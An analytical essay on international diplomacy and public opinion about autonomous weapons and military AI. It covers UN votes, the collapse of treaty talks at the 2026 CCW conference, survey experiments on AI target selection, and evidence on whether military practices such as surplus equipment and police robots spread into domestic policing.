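The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a text. Its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding, but they record governments' positions. The figures below come from *Large majority against killer robots* (2023), Human Rights Watch (2024) and two UN summaries, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The last column shows the remainder of the 193 member states.

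| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, in committee | 164 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | 26 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |

Support for UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons has been flat through the fighting in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. In November 2023, 164 states voted yes in committee, and in October 2026 the number was 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Yes votes did rise by 14 between the December votes of 2023 and 2024, but mostly because of attendance, since the 164 states had already voted yes in committee. If those wars were changing what most governments declare, these votes should show it, although support for such a mild resolution is a crude measure.

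The opposition has changed more than the support. The United States voted for the resolution in committee in 2023 and against it in December 2025, and Israel went from abstaining to voting against. The text had become somewhat firmer by then, since the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* asked for the Geneva work to be completed "with a view to future negotiations". But that phrase probably does not fully explain the American reversal. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes that the United States also switched from yes to no on a separate resolution about military AI. The likelier cause is a new administration that generally dislikes such texts.

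India moved the other way. Computer Weekly lists it among the five countries that opposed the resolution in committee in 2023, along with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia, but by December 2025 it was neither opposing nor abstaining. Poland, which was not listed as opposing or abstaining in 2023, abstained in 2025. It moved away from support, or at least from neutrality, while a war continued across its border. Poland's shift fits the theory that threat drives acceptance but doesn't confirm it, because the voting record doesn't include countries' reasons.

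States sometimes vote against a resolution even though they support its principle. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted no, although in 2022 all three had promised to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### How "negotiate" disappeared

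The CCW could have started treaty negotiations at its Review Conference in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol within 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A protocol would be a binding addition to the convention, like the one that banned blinding lasers. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru then proposed a slower version, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

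Russia blocked the conference's opening session over the European Union's right to speak, and the delegates never formally adopted an agenda, former UN nuclear official Tariq Rauf told Deen (2026) in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. They worked informally all week.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but Rauf describes the same final changes. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening every operative part of the proposal was in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The proposal now included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another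 sentence suggested that the new text would mostly clarify existing law.

*UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian, describes how supporters of a treaty gave way during the last night of talks. On Friday the chair's screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anybody could explain. This became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Both phrases had been removed by half past three, and the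 talks ended just before five.

Russia was responsible for the last cuts to the text, but Løvold also blames the United States for weakening it earlier in the week. According to Jurist, Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already governs such weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Neither argued in public that machines should be free to choose whom to kill. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would expect the norm to survive a dispute like this over what it requires, unless the dispute became permanent. This one now runs to at least 2028.

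Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, defended the outcome of the UN talks as a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might have fallen short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

### Who wants a treaty, and what can happen by 2028

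Counts of the treaty's supporters differ partly because organisations define support differently. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, recorded that the number of states in favour of moving to negotiations rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) puts the number at 76 by September, including 70 parties to the CCW. The campaigners' figure of 98 in November is larger partly because it includes states that are only open to negotiating a binding instrument, according to Jurist.

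The jump of 30 states in a week probably came from governments that already agreed with one another deciding to say so together, rather than from governments changing their views on weapons. The numbers are therefore a better guide to diplomatic organisation than to how fast the norm is spreading.

The experts will draft a text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any of the 128 parties can still block either one. One way around a block is Article 8 of the convention, which requires the UN to convene a negotiating conference open to all states if a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The 70 parties that backed negotiations in September would be enough, although a government that supports negotiating by consensus may not support a conference that other parties oppose.

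The other way is to negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. Norway did this with cluster munitions, starting talks in Oslo that led to a ban in 2008. Deen quotes Rauf's view that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do the same. The United States, Russia and Israel never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too. A written norm can also fail under threat, even in countries that have long obeyed it. Several European states recently left the landmine ban because they fear Russia.

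### Where the split runs

It would be neat if the states that use autonomous weapons opposed rules and the rest supported them. The record is messier. Of all UN members, including the 89 or so states with air defence systems, only 13 opposed the resolution or abstained in December 2025, and 16 did not vote. Even if every one of those 29 had air defences,

89 − 13 − 16 = 60

operators would still have voted for it. Living with automated defences for decades has not made most governments hostile to rules on autonomous weapons. They may of course expect the rules to leave those defences alone, which is what Bode would predict.

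Ukraine's position is even harder to determine. It has tested drones that select their own targets, and it abstained on the resolution in 2024. In 2025 it neither opposed nor abstained, so it either voted yes or was among the 16 states that did not vote. It has not joined Russia and the United States in opposition, although it has the strongest case of any country for avoiding restrictions. Germany and France, both large arms producers, were among 50 states that called for a strict negotiating mandate in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

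SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that treating the debate as a simple choice for or against a treaty hides much common ground. The warning is reasonable, as both sides affirm human responsibility. But they have grown further apart since 2023 on whether that responsibility should become a binding rule, because the United States and Israel moved towards Russia's position while the majority asked for more. The texts show little general erosion of the norm and only slight hardening. The clearest movement is among a few military powers that want to keep their options open. At least two of them had been using AI to help choose targets before they voted no.

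## What the public accepts, and whether it has changed

UN votes record the positions governments declare, but researchers have to use surveys to find out what the public accepts. Few respondents have ever seen the weapons they are asked about, and a small change in the question can move the results by more than ten percentage points.

Public opinion on autonomous weapons matters legally as well as politically. Under the Martens clause, which goes back to the Hague Convention of 1899, the "dictates of the public conscience" still count where no specific rule covers a weapon. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but it assumed that the public found them repugnant, which nobody had properly checked.

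### A dispute about how to ask

In May 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter used the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans about weapons that could act without human involvement. According to *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013), a release from Carpenter's university, 55 per cent opposed them, including 39 per cent who were strongly opposed, and nearly 20 per cent were not sure. Critics had accused campaigners of frightening people with the phrase "killer robots", so Carpenter used it with some respondents and "fully autonomous weapons" with others. The wording made no significant difference. Supporters generally said they wanted to protect the troops, yet 73 per cent of active-duty respondents disapproved, more than in any other group. The 73 per cent figure is unreliable because a sample of 1,000 adults probably includes very few serving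 soldiers.

Michael Horowitz then put a similar question to a convenience sample, chosen for ease of recruitment and not representative of the country. In this sample, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Support was higher among other respondents, who were told that the weapons would protect American troops or that they worked better than the alternatives. He concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violated the public conscience.

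Carpenter objected in Duck of Minerva, a blog on international affairs, that leading questions produce the answers they suggest. The scenarios also gave respondents reasons to favour the weapons but didn't mention risks, such as a robot malfunctioning or killing civilians. Carpenter's main objection was that when people accept a weapon because an expert says it is necessary, this shows that they can be persuaded to set their conscience aside, not that they lack one. Carpenter took polls on torture as a model. Paul Gronke, Darius Rejali and their collaborators found that a majority of Americans opposed torture throughout the Bush years, even in scenarios written to favour it. That finding also counts against McKeown's claim that Americans had come to accept torture as a useful weapon.

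Horowitz replied that the experiment had never claimed to measure conscience directly. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so their first answer may hardly be an opinion. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners will supply the context that a neutral question leaves out. A neutral question also doesn't separate opposition to autonomous weapons from a pacifist's opposition to all weapons. Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed, and a scenario in which the weapons performed worse would presumably only increase their opposition, so Horowitz had left it out.

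Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiment mostly answer different questions. The survey is the better baseline, and the experiment is the better guide to what might happen once a government wants the weapon. People get a great deal of context during a war, much of it from armies, so testing whether battlefield use shifts opinion requires experiments like Horowitz's. But Carpenter is right that such scenarios present it as a fact that the weapon works, which people dispute in a real war.

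### What changes people's minds

A later experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, dealt with the problem of pacifists by making both options drones. In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. Its commander has learned of a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a drone whose pilot picks the target or one whose computer does. Respondents said which drone they preferred, some after reading figures from earlier operations on how often each type mistook civilians for insurgents.

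| What respondents read | Odds ratio, compared with the row above | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rate of error | | 7% |
| Both drones equally likely to misidentify civilians | 2.01 | about 13% |
| Piloted drone modestly more likely to | 10.24 | about 61% |
| Piloted drone much more likely to | 1.24 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

The last three percentages are estimates worked out from the odds ratios. Seven per cent corresponds to odds of 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Multiplying by the first ratio gives

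0.075 × 2.01 ≈ 0.15, and 0.15 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 13 per cent,

and the other two follow in the same way.

The jump from 13 to 61 per cent is unusually large for an experiment on public opinion, and it means that much of the initial aversion came from beliefs about accuracy. A separate group of 300 Americans, asked to guess the risk of misidentification, gave an average of about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. People who think the autonomous drone is that much more likely to kill the wrong people have a reason to reject it even if they don't object to it in principle.

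Roughly a third of respondents still chose the pilot after reading that this put civilians at much greater risk. They may object to the machine whatever its results, or they may not have believed the figures. In the smaller group, people who guessed that the risks were about equal also tended to prefer the pilot. So some people do seem to oppose the machine however accurate it is, but they are far fewer than the 93 per cent who chose the pilot at the start.

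Arguments about accountability and human dignity, both prominent in the debate about a ban, had little effect. Telling some respondents that officers in the chain of command would answer for unlawful deaths did not raise support for the autonomous drone. In another sample of 1,037 people, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for the drone's mistakes, but they were no more likely than others to reject it. The evidence on human dignity was weak. The researchers measured concern for it partly by asking about a machine that executes prisoners, and the answers may reflect views on the death penalty as much as views on war.

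Opponents do give moral reasons when a pollster asks about them. In a 2020 multinational Ipsos survey, cited by Rosendorf and colleagues, 66 per cent of those who opposed autonomous weapons thought that delegating lethal decisions to machines would cross a moral line. In the drone experiment, respondents explained their choice in their own words. Most of those who preferred the pilot and had read nothing about errors wrote about mistakes. Both kinds of answer can be sincere, since a person may feel that delegation crosses a moral line and still care more about which drone kills fewer villagers.

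The experiment may be a poor forecast of public opinion. Respondents had to pick one drone or the other and could not call off the strike. No group read a scenario in which the autonomous drone was less accurate, so Carpenter's complaint about one-sided scenarios still applies. No army has published figures like those in the scenario. Psychologists have found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, so a well-publicised disaster might lower support more than an equally well-publicised success would raise it.

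The sensitivity to risk extends beyond Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of misidentification had similar effects in all four countries, though Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. That matters because earlier experiments had mostly used terrorists, whom respondents might have been unusually willing to have a machine kill.

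*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with representative American samples that varied how much of the work a machine did. Greater autonomy had little effect on whether people thought the system reliable, which is hard to reconcile with the guesses of 55 and 37 per cent. But it reduced the kind of trust people place in another person, and it led them to blame the drone's operator less when civilians died. This complicates Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person absorbs the blame. Armies and courts may treat operators that way, but the public seems readier to excuse them. That is fairer to operators, though it could also make a mistaken strike less politically damaging if the blame does not pass to the commanders or officials who chose the system.

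Americans' support for autonomous weapons depends partly on what other countries do. Gallup's 2025 survey, summarised in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall), found that 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 per cent opposed it. Asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first, 53 per cent were in favour and 32 per cent against. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,500 Americans in which support rose when people learned that rivals were developing such weapons, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear cannot easily explain the effect of allies. It looks more like the effect of a precedent, with other countries' conduct making the weapons seem normal, although some respondents may just not have wanted to fall behind.

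Competition did not reduce respondents' support for international limits on battlefield AI. Many people apparently would prefer that no country had AI weapons but want their own to have them if others do, so campaigners for limits and defence ministers seeking the weapons can both accurately cite public support.

### Nine countries, six uses

Most of these studies cover only weapons that choose their own targets. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) covers six military uses of AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, who rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three of the uses were not lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and steering drones that disrupt enemy communications. Average ratings for the other three appear below,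 beside respondents' agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

| Country | AI identifies possible targets for air strikes | AI suggests attacks during combat | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Machines should never decide about life and death alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
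| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

Respondents in every country rated fully autonomous lethal force lowest of the six uses. Its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in Britain, and even there the difference was within sampling error. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) Software that identifies possible targets, the kind Israel used in Gaza and the United States used in Iran, scored well above the midpoint in every country.

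The last two columns are hard to reconcile. The average American agreed strongly that machines should never make such decisions alone, then rated a machine that destroys enemy units without human intervention as slightly more appropriate than not. The wording explains some of this. The item describes a "defense system", which may have made people think of something like Phalanx, and "enemy units" could be vehicles. Some may also have felt that an army controls a system by deciding to switch it on. People also tend to agree too readily with survey statements that sound right. Jungherr and colleagues expect that respondents would have applied the principle more strongly to an offensive weapon, which seems likely.

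An average near the middle can also reflect wide disagreement rather than shared lukewarm views, as it did among Americans. Their ratings of the lethal system had a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, of 1.97. It would have been 2 if equal numbers had chosen each of the seven points.

In France, 28.5 per cent of people said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 per cent in China. People with stronger principled opposition were more likely to give no rating, so the averages in the table probably slightly overstate public acceptance.

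A general belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of a person's ratings. With other attitudes held equal, people one standard deviation higher in this belief rated the six uses 0.63 points higher on average. Hawkishness, meaning a readiness to use military force, came second at 0.23 points. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy lowered ratings by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the autonomous lethal system alone, it lowered the rating by 0.17 points, while belief in AI's benefits raised it by 0.74. Jungherr and colleagues cite research by Horowitz and Maxey (2026) showing that some people oppose these weapons from moral conviction and others because of the results they expect. The scale used by Jungherr and colleagues measures only moral opposition, so it misses objections based on expected results, such as the concern that the machine will hit the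 wrong people.

Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who saw greater risks in AI supported its military use more. Perhaps they thought their own country could not do without such a dangerous technology. Another possibility is that some respondents choose high numbers whatever the question. If so, the survey would understate how much principled opposition reduces support, because those respondents would score high on both principled opposition and support.

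The survey is a rough test of whether threat drives acceptance, and it supports the idea only moderately. Taiwan, which neighbours a hostile China, gave the autonomous system its highest rating. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia, rated it lower than Spain or Italy did. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for the six uses was between countries. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive, but support differed by only about 0.3 points between complete trust and none. Comparisons between countries are approximate because people in different places may use the same scale differently.

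### Did any of the wars move opinion?

None of these studies alone can show whether opinion has changed, since each measured it only once. Comparing one with an older survey helps only if both asked the same questions in the same order and recruited people the same way, and surveys on this subject rarely have.

Two polls taken around the start of the Iran war on 28 February 2026 don't establish that the war made Americans more accepting of AI weapons. Three days before it began, the polling firm Morning Consult asked Americans about AI-controlled weapons for ITIF, a technology think tank. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 21 per cent supported developing and deploying them, while 49 per cent supported researching but not deploying them. A week into the war, the same firm polled for ARI, the group that wants a minimum time for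 human decisions. ARI's *AI Military Use Survey topline* (2026) reports that 29 per cent agreed that AI weapons may decide alone to kill and 57 per cent disagreed. The eight-point gap between 21 and 29 per cent could easily have appeared in peacetime, because ITIF offered a middle option, research without deployment, while ARI asked people to agree or disagree with a statement.

That same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether they supported the military using AI to select targets. The table lists this third question with the others.

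| When | What Americans were judging | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 (Carpenter) | Fully autonomous weapons | about 25% | 55% |
| 2015 (Horowitz) | Much the same, convenience sample | 38% | 48% |
| 2025 (Vigers and Lall) | Developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons | 39% | 48% |
| 25 February 2026 (ITIF) | Developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons | 21% | 49% for research only |
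| 6–8 March 2026 (ARI) | AI weapons deciding alone to kill | 29% | 57% |
| 19–23 March 2026 (Quinnipiac) | The military using AI to select targets | 36% | 51% |

In the five polls that asked a simple yes-or-no question, opposition stayed between 48 and 57 per cent over thirteen years. Opposition therefore probably did not collapse, but the polls are weak evidence that opinion stayed the same. In the Gallup survey, adding one assumption about other countries raised support by 14 points within a single sample, so differences in wording between the polls could hide a real shift of that size.

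The Quinnipiac result also looks very different from the American figures in the nine-country survey, where people rated AI that "identifies" potential targets at 4.85 out of 7. Respondents may have taken "select", but not "identify", to mean making a decision, the ambiguity Roff found in the Pentagon's definition. The war may also have made people less favorable to such software, since almost all the fieldwork for the nine-country survey, which ran from 28 January to 2 March, came before the first strikes on Iran and the deaths at the school in Minab. Or respondents could have been judging the war itself, which most voters opposed in early March, as Quinnipiac University Poll's *U.S. Military Action Against Iran* (2026) found. Repeating Quinnipiac's question about target selection in a more peaceful year would help to separate these explanations.

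The nearest thing to a proper repeated measure comes from the University of Maryland. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey in which people read a briefing and the best arguments on each side before answering. In March 2024, 81 per cent wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. By the summer of 2025 the figure was 74 per cent. The later survey had a margin of error of 3 points, and if the earlier one had the same, the margin for the difference between them is

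√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points,

so a fall of 7 is probably real, provided the wording was the same.

A general loss of enthusiasm for regulating AI could have caused the fall, but the same surveys contain a check on that. They asked about five domestic rules, such as government tests for AI programs and labels on deepfakes. Support for these changed by −2, +1, +2, −4 and −3 points, an average of −1.2. Subtracting that from the change on the treaty leaves

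−7 − (−1.2) = −5.8 points

that applied to the weapons treaty in particular. This is the most direct sign of movement in any of the polls, and it is towards acceptance. It does not identify a cause. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza continued through those months, but the United States also changed presidents, rivalry with China went on, and the question covered an international agency to enforce the ban, which some people may dislike for its own sake. A fall of 7 points also left three-quarters of respondents in favour of a ban.

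Americans' view of AI in general has moved in the opposite direction. Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the September figure as 53 per cent. If Jungherr and colleagues are right that people judge military AI largely by what they think of AI, this should have lowered support for military AI even if no war had influenced opinion. This is the common-cause problem again, but here the third factor, opinion of AI in general, could hide a rise in acceptance caused by a war.

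Differences by age are some evidence against the idea that people come to accept AI targeting simply by getting used to it. Generation Z, born from 1997 on, has grown up with drone strikes in the news and knows AI tools better than older people do. If familiarity alone made delegation acceptable, Generation Z should support it more than older people do. Yet in the March poll it opposed AI target selection by 69 to 24 per cent, while those born before 1946 supported it by 47 to 32. This gap does not prove that exposure causes distrust, because young and old people differ in many other ways, including their politics.

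Party loyalty may come to matter more than either. In the Maryland survey, Republicans and Democrats backed the treaty about equally, at 75 and 77 per cent. YouGov (2026) asked in March, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools. Democrats said yes by 64 to 10 per cent, while Republicans preferred to let the military use the tools as it liked, by 47 to 24. The question was partly about corporate power, so it does not cleanly measure views on weapons. Still, the split fits Horowitz's expectation that people with weak opinions will take their cue from leaders once leaders start to argue.

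Most Americans watched the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran from a distance. A war would be more likely to change minds where people depend on the weapons or fear them, but the nine-country survey did not cover Ukraine, Israel or Russia. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Lushenko and colleagues showed representative samples of Americans and Israelis the same drone strikes, varying whether an operator or a machine made the decision and how words or pictures presented the target. They included Israelis partly to find out how the war in Gaza affects support. The essay gives the design but no results. Any gap between the two countries could predate the war, since Israelis have lived with targeted killing and automated air defence for decades. Asking Israelis the same questions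 again after some years of quiet would be a better test of the war's effect.

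## Does acceptance in war spread to civilian decisions?

Bode expects people who accept less human control in war to accept less of it in policing, welfare and employment too. Polls about weapons cannot test this, because voters can change their minds about drones without changing how a police department uses robots or an insurer reviews claims. Acceptance could spread from war to civilian life by at least five routes, and each would leave different evidence.

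| Route | What would show it at work | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus equipment | Police who receive more military gear, for reasons unrelated to crime, begin to act differently | Strong that gear spreads, disputed on violence, none on delegation |
| People who change jobs | Records show a veteran or contractor introducing a military procedure | Good historical cases, none yet involving AI |
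| Firms that sell to both markets | A civilian product keeps the short human check of its military version | Shared suppliers are common; shared standards are conjecture |
| Legal analogy | A court, law or official memo cites a military use to justify a civilian one | Very little, and some analogies run the other way |
| Attitudes | People who learn of a battlefield use become readier to accept a civilian one | Conjecture |

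### The boomerang effect

In *Tyranny Comes Home*, the economists Coyne and Hall argue that methods of control a government tries abroad return to its own country. A government faces fewer legal limits abroad, so it can experiment there. Its soldiers and officials acquire skills and working habits, then take jobs in public agencies or security companies, where those skills are worth money. Their equipment comes home too, and local authorities come to depend on the central government that pays for it.

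The best example for this argument is the SWAT team. After the Watts riots of 1965, the Los Angeles police wanted better ways to control crowds. John Nelson, who had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit in Vietnam, proposed small squads modelled on his unit. Inspector Daryl Gates approved the idea, and the first teams formed in 1967. Gates later wrote, "We watched with interest what was happening in Vietnam," and described marines teaching the police about guerrilla warfare. This evidence is unusually direct because the people who copied the practice said where they had found it.

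The other main case is surveillance. Ralph Van Deman, an army officer, kept files on prominent Filipinos after the United States occupied the Philippines in 1898. When he came home in 1902, the army had little use for his skills, and that changed only with the threat of the First World War. In May 1917, just after the country entered the war, he got to set up a military intelligence division, which went on to investigate Americans on a huge scale.

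Both cases suggest that methods used in wars abroad are adopted at home for domestic reasons. SWAT teams went out about 3,000 times in 1980 and some 45,000 times a year by the early 2000s. Most of that growth came long after Vietnam, and the campaign against drugs probably explains more of it than any war does.

Coyne and Hall argue that some methods used abroad are later adopted at home, and that this happens more easily when the methods are less visible. King Leopold's agents mutilated people in the Congo, but Belgium did not adopt such methods at home, where citizens would have seen them and objected. Software is a worrying case because people may never find out that a program has put them on a police list.

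Some historians think the boomerang is the wrong image. Morefield's *Beyond boomerang* argues that the image misses how closely state violence at home and abroad have been entangled. It draws on Stuart Schrader's book *Badges without Borders*, which describes policing and counterinsurgency methods circulating around the world. Gilman (2020), in *The Chickens of Empire Come Home to Roost*, summarizes the book's thesis as policing is counterinsurgency, and vice versa. If so, a method that looks like a military import may have started with the police. Another weakness of Coyne and Hall's cases is that they are all successes. Estimating how often methods return would also require a list of those that armies used abroad but police never adopted.

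### What military equipment did to American police

The 1033 Program lets police departments take equipment that the Pentagon no longer needs, paying only for transport and repairs. *Police safety, killings by the police* (Masera, 2021) reports that the program handed out only about $130 million worth between 1997 and 2009. As American troops left Iraq and Afghanistan, that rose to an average of $226 million a year from 2010 to 2014. The end of the two wars gave police more military equipment, but researchers disagree about whether it changed how police behaved.

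Delehanty, Mewhirter and colleagues argue in *Militarization and police violence* that people who have a tool tend to use it even when another would be better. One of the researchers wrote in Route Fifty's *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020) that, in four states, the police agencies that received the most military gear killed civilians at more than twice the rate of those that received the least. But departments that expect violence may ask for more gear, so the violence may partly explain the equipment.

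Masera got around this problem by comparing departments near a depot with departments equally close to a military base that had no depot. An official has to visit a depot to inspect each item, so departments near one tend to get more equipment. The extra equipment led to about 64 more killings by police a year after 2010, or 8.4 per cent of those involving firearms. It also led to 12,440 more assaults on officers a year.

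Kenneth Lowande studied the Obama administration's recall of certain weapons and vehicles from police departments, using localities that were exempt for arbitrary reasons as a natural comparison group. Mummolo reports in *Re-evaluating police militarization* that the recall had no discernible effect on crime or on assaults against officers. Lowande also found that departments return or destroy about one in five weapons within five years, so a study that adds up everything a department has ever received will overstate what the department still has. University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020) points out that this problem also affects studies that blame the equipment for violence. Masera measured militarisation by adding up past deliveries, so the figure of 64 deaths is less certain than it looks.

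Masera's and Lowande's results on officers' safety are hard to reconcile. If the equipment provoked thousands of assaults a year, recalling some of it should have prevented some assaults. Officers may have kept their more aggressive habits after losing the gear, as Coyne and Hall would expect, since they think such changes are hard to reverse. The recall may also have been too small to make a difference.

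In 2017, the Justice Department justified lifting Obama's limits on military equipment for police partly by citing two papers that found the equipment reduced crime. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021), by Anna Gunderson and colleagues, showed that those findings rested on flawed data and disappeared with better data. In 2025 the White House was again planning to expand police militarisation, according to *Trump Wants To Revive the Militarization of Police* (Tuccille, 2025). Permission for police to have this equipment has gone back and forth with the party in power, which looks more like ordinary politics than a norm drifting in one direction.

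This research all concerns equipment, such as rifles and armoured trucks, that leaves every decision to the officer. The 1033 Program shows that a war can change what police carry and perhaps how often they shoot, but it is not yet evidence of whether they would let software choose whom to shoot.

### Two American cities and the police robot

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot dead five police officers in Dallas. After negotiations failed, police killed him by detonating a pound of C4 explosive carried by a bomb-disposal robot. It was the first such killing by an American police department, according to KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting*. "We saw no other option but to use our bomb robot," Police Chief David Brown told reporters, as quoted in Live Science's *'Bomb Robot' Kills Dallas Shooter*.

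Fortune (2016) named two likely models for the robot, both of which the armed forces had used for bomb disposal. Peter Singer, who writes about robots in war, recalled that American soldiers in Iraq had improvised a similar weapon by attaching mines to one of these models, the MARCbot. But Brown explained the decision by citing the danger to officers, not military precedent. The police may have arrived at the idea independently, since anyone who had a robot and explosives and faced a cornered gunman might think of it.

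Dallas is also a poor example of delegation. People steered the robot, identified Johnson, decided to kill him and set off the charge. The robot only let them do it from a distance, as a drone does for its pilot. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reports that prosecutors presented the death to a grand jury, as they must with every police shooting in Texas, and that the grand jury declined to bring charges.

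Six years later, San Francisco considered a written policy allowing such killings. A 2021 California law requires local politicians to approve their police force's rules for military-style equipment, so the Board of Supervisors held a public vote. On 29 November 2022, the board voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme circumstances. San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots 22-172* (2022) called this a "last resort option".

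The approval lasted a week. After protests, the board voted unanimously to forbid using robots for deadly force for now, but sent the issue back to a committee that could revive it (CBS News' *San Francisco "killer police robots" plan put on hold*). Gordon Mar, a supervisor who changed sides, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind* (2022).

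Mar treated precedent as a reason for restraint, and other politicians may also hold back if they expect to be copied. Restraint was probably more likely because the proposal was public and easy to picture. Far fewer people would have noticed if the police had bought software that ranked suspects by how dangerous they were. The San Francisco case therefore supports the idea that norms hold when someone has to defend a change openly, but it can't show what happens to changes that nobody has to announce.

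### Newer police and border cases

Most newer cases involve watching people rather than killing them. According to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), hundreds of American police departments have met one of the requirements for sending drones to emergencies ahead of officers. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) mentions Roborder, a European Union project for protecting borders with swarms of drones. In both cases, drones take over the work of finding people, which in war is the first step in the kill chain, but an officer or border guard still decides what to do about them.

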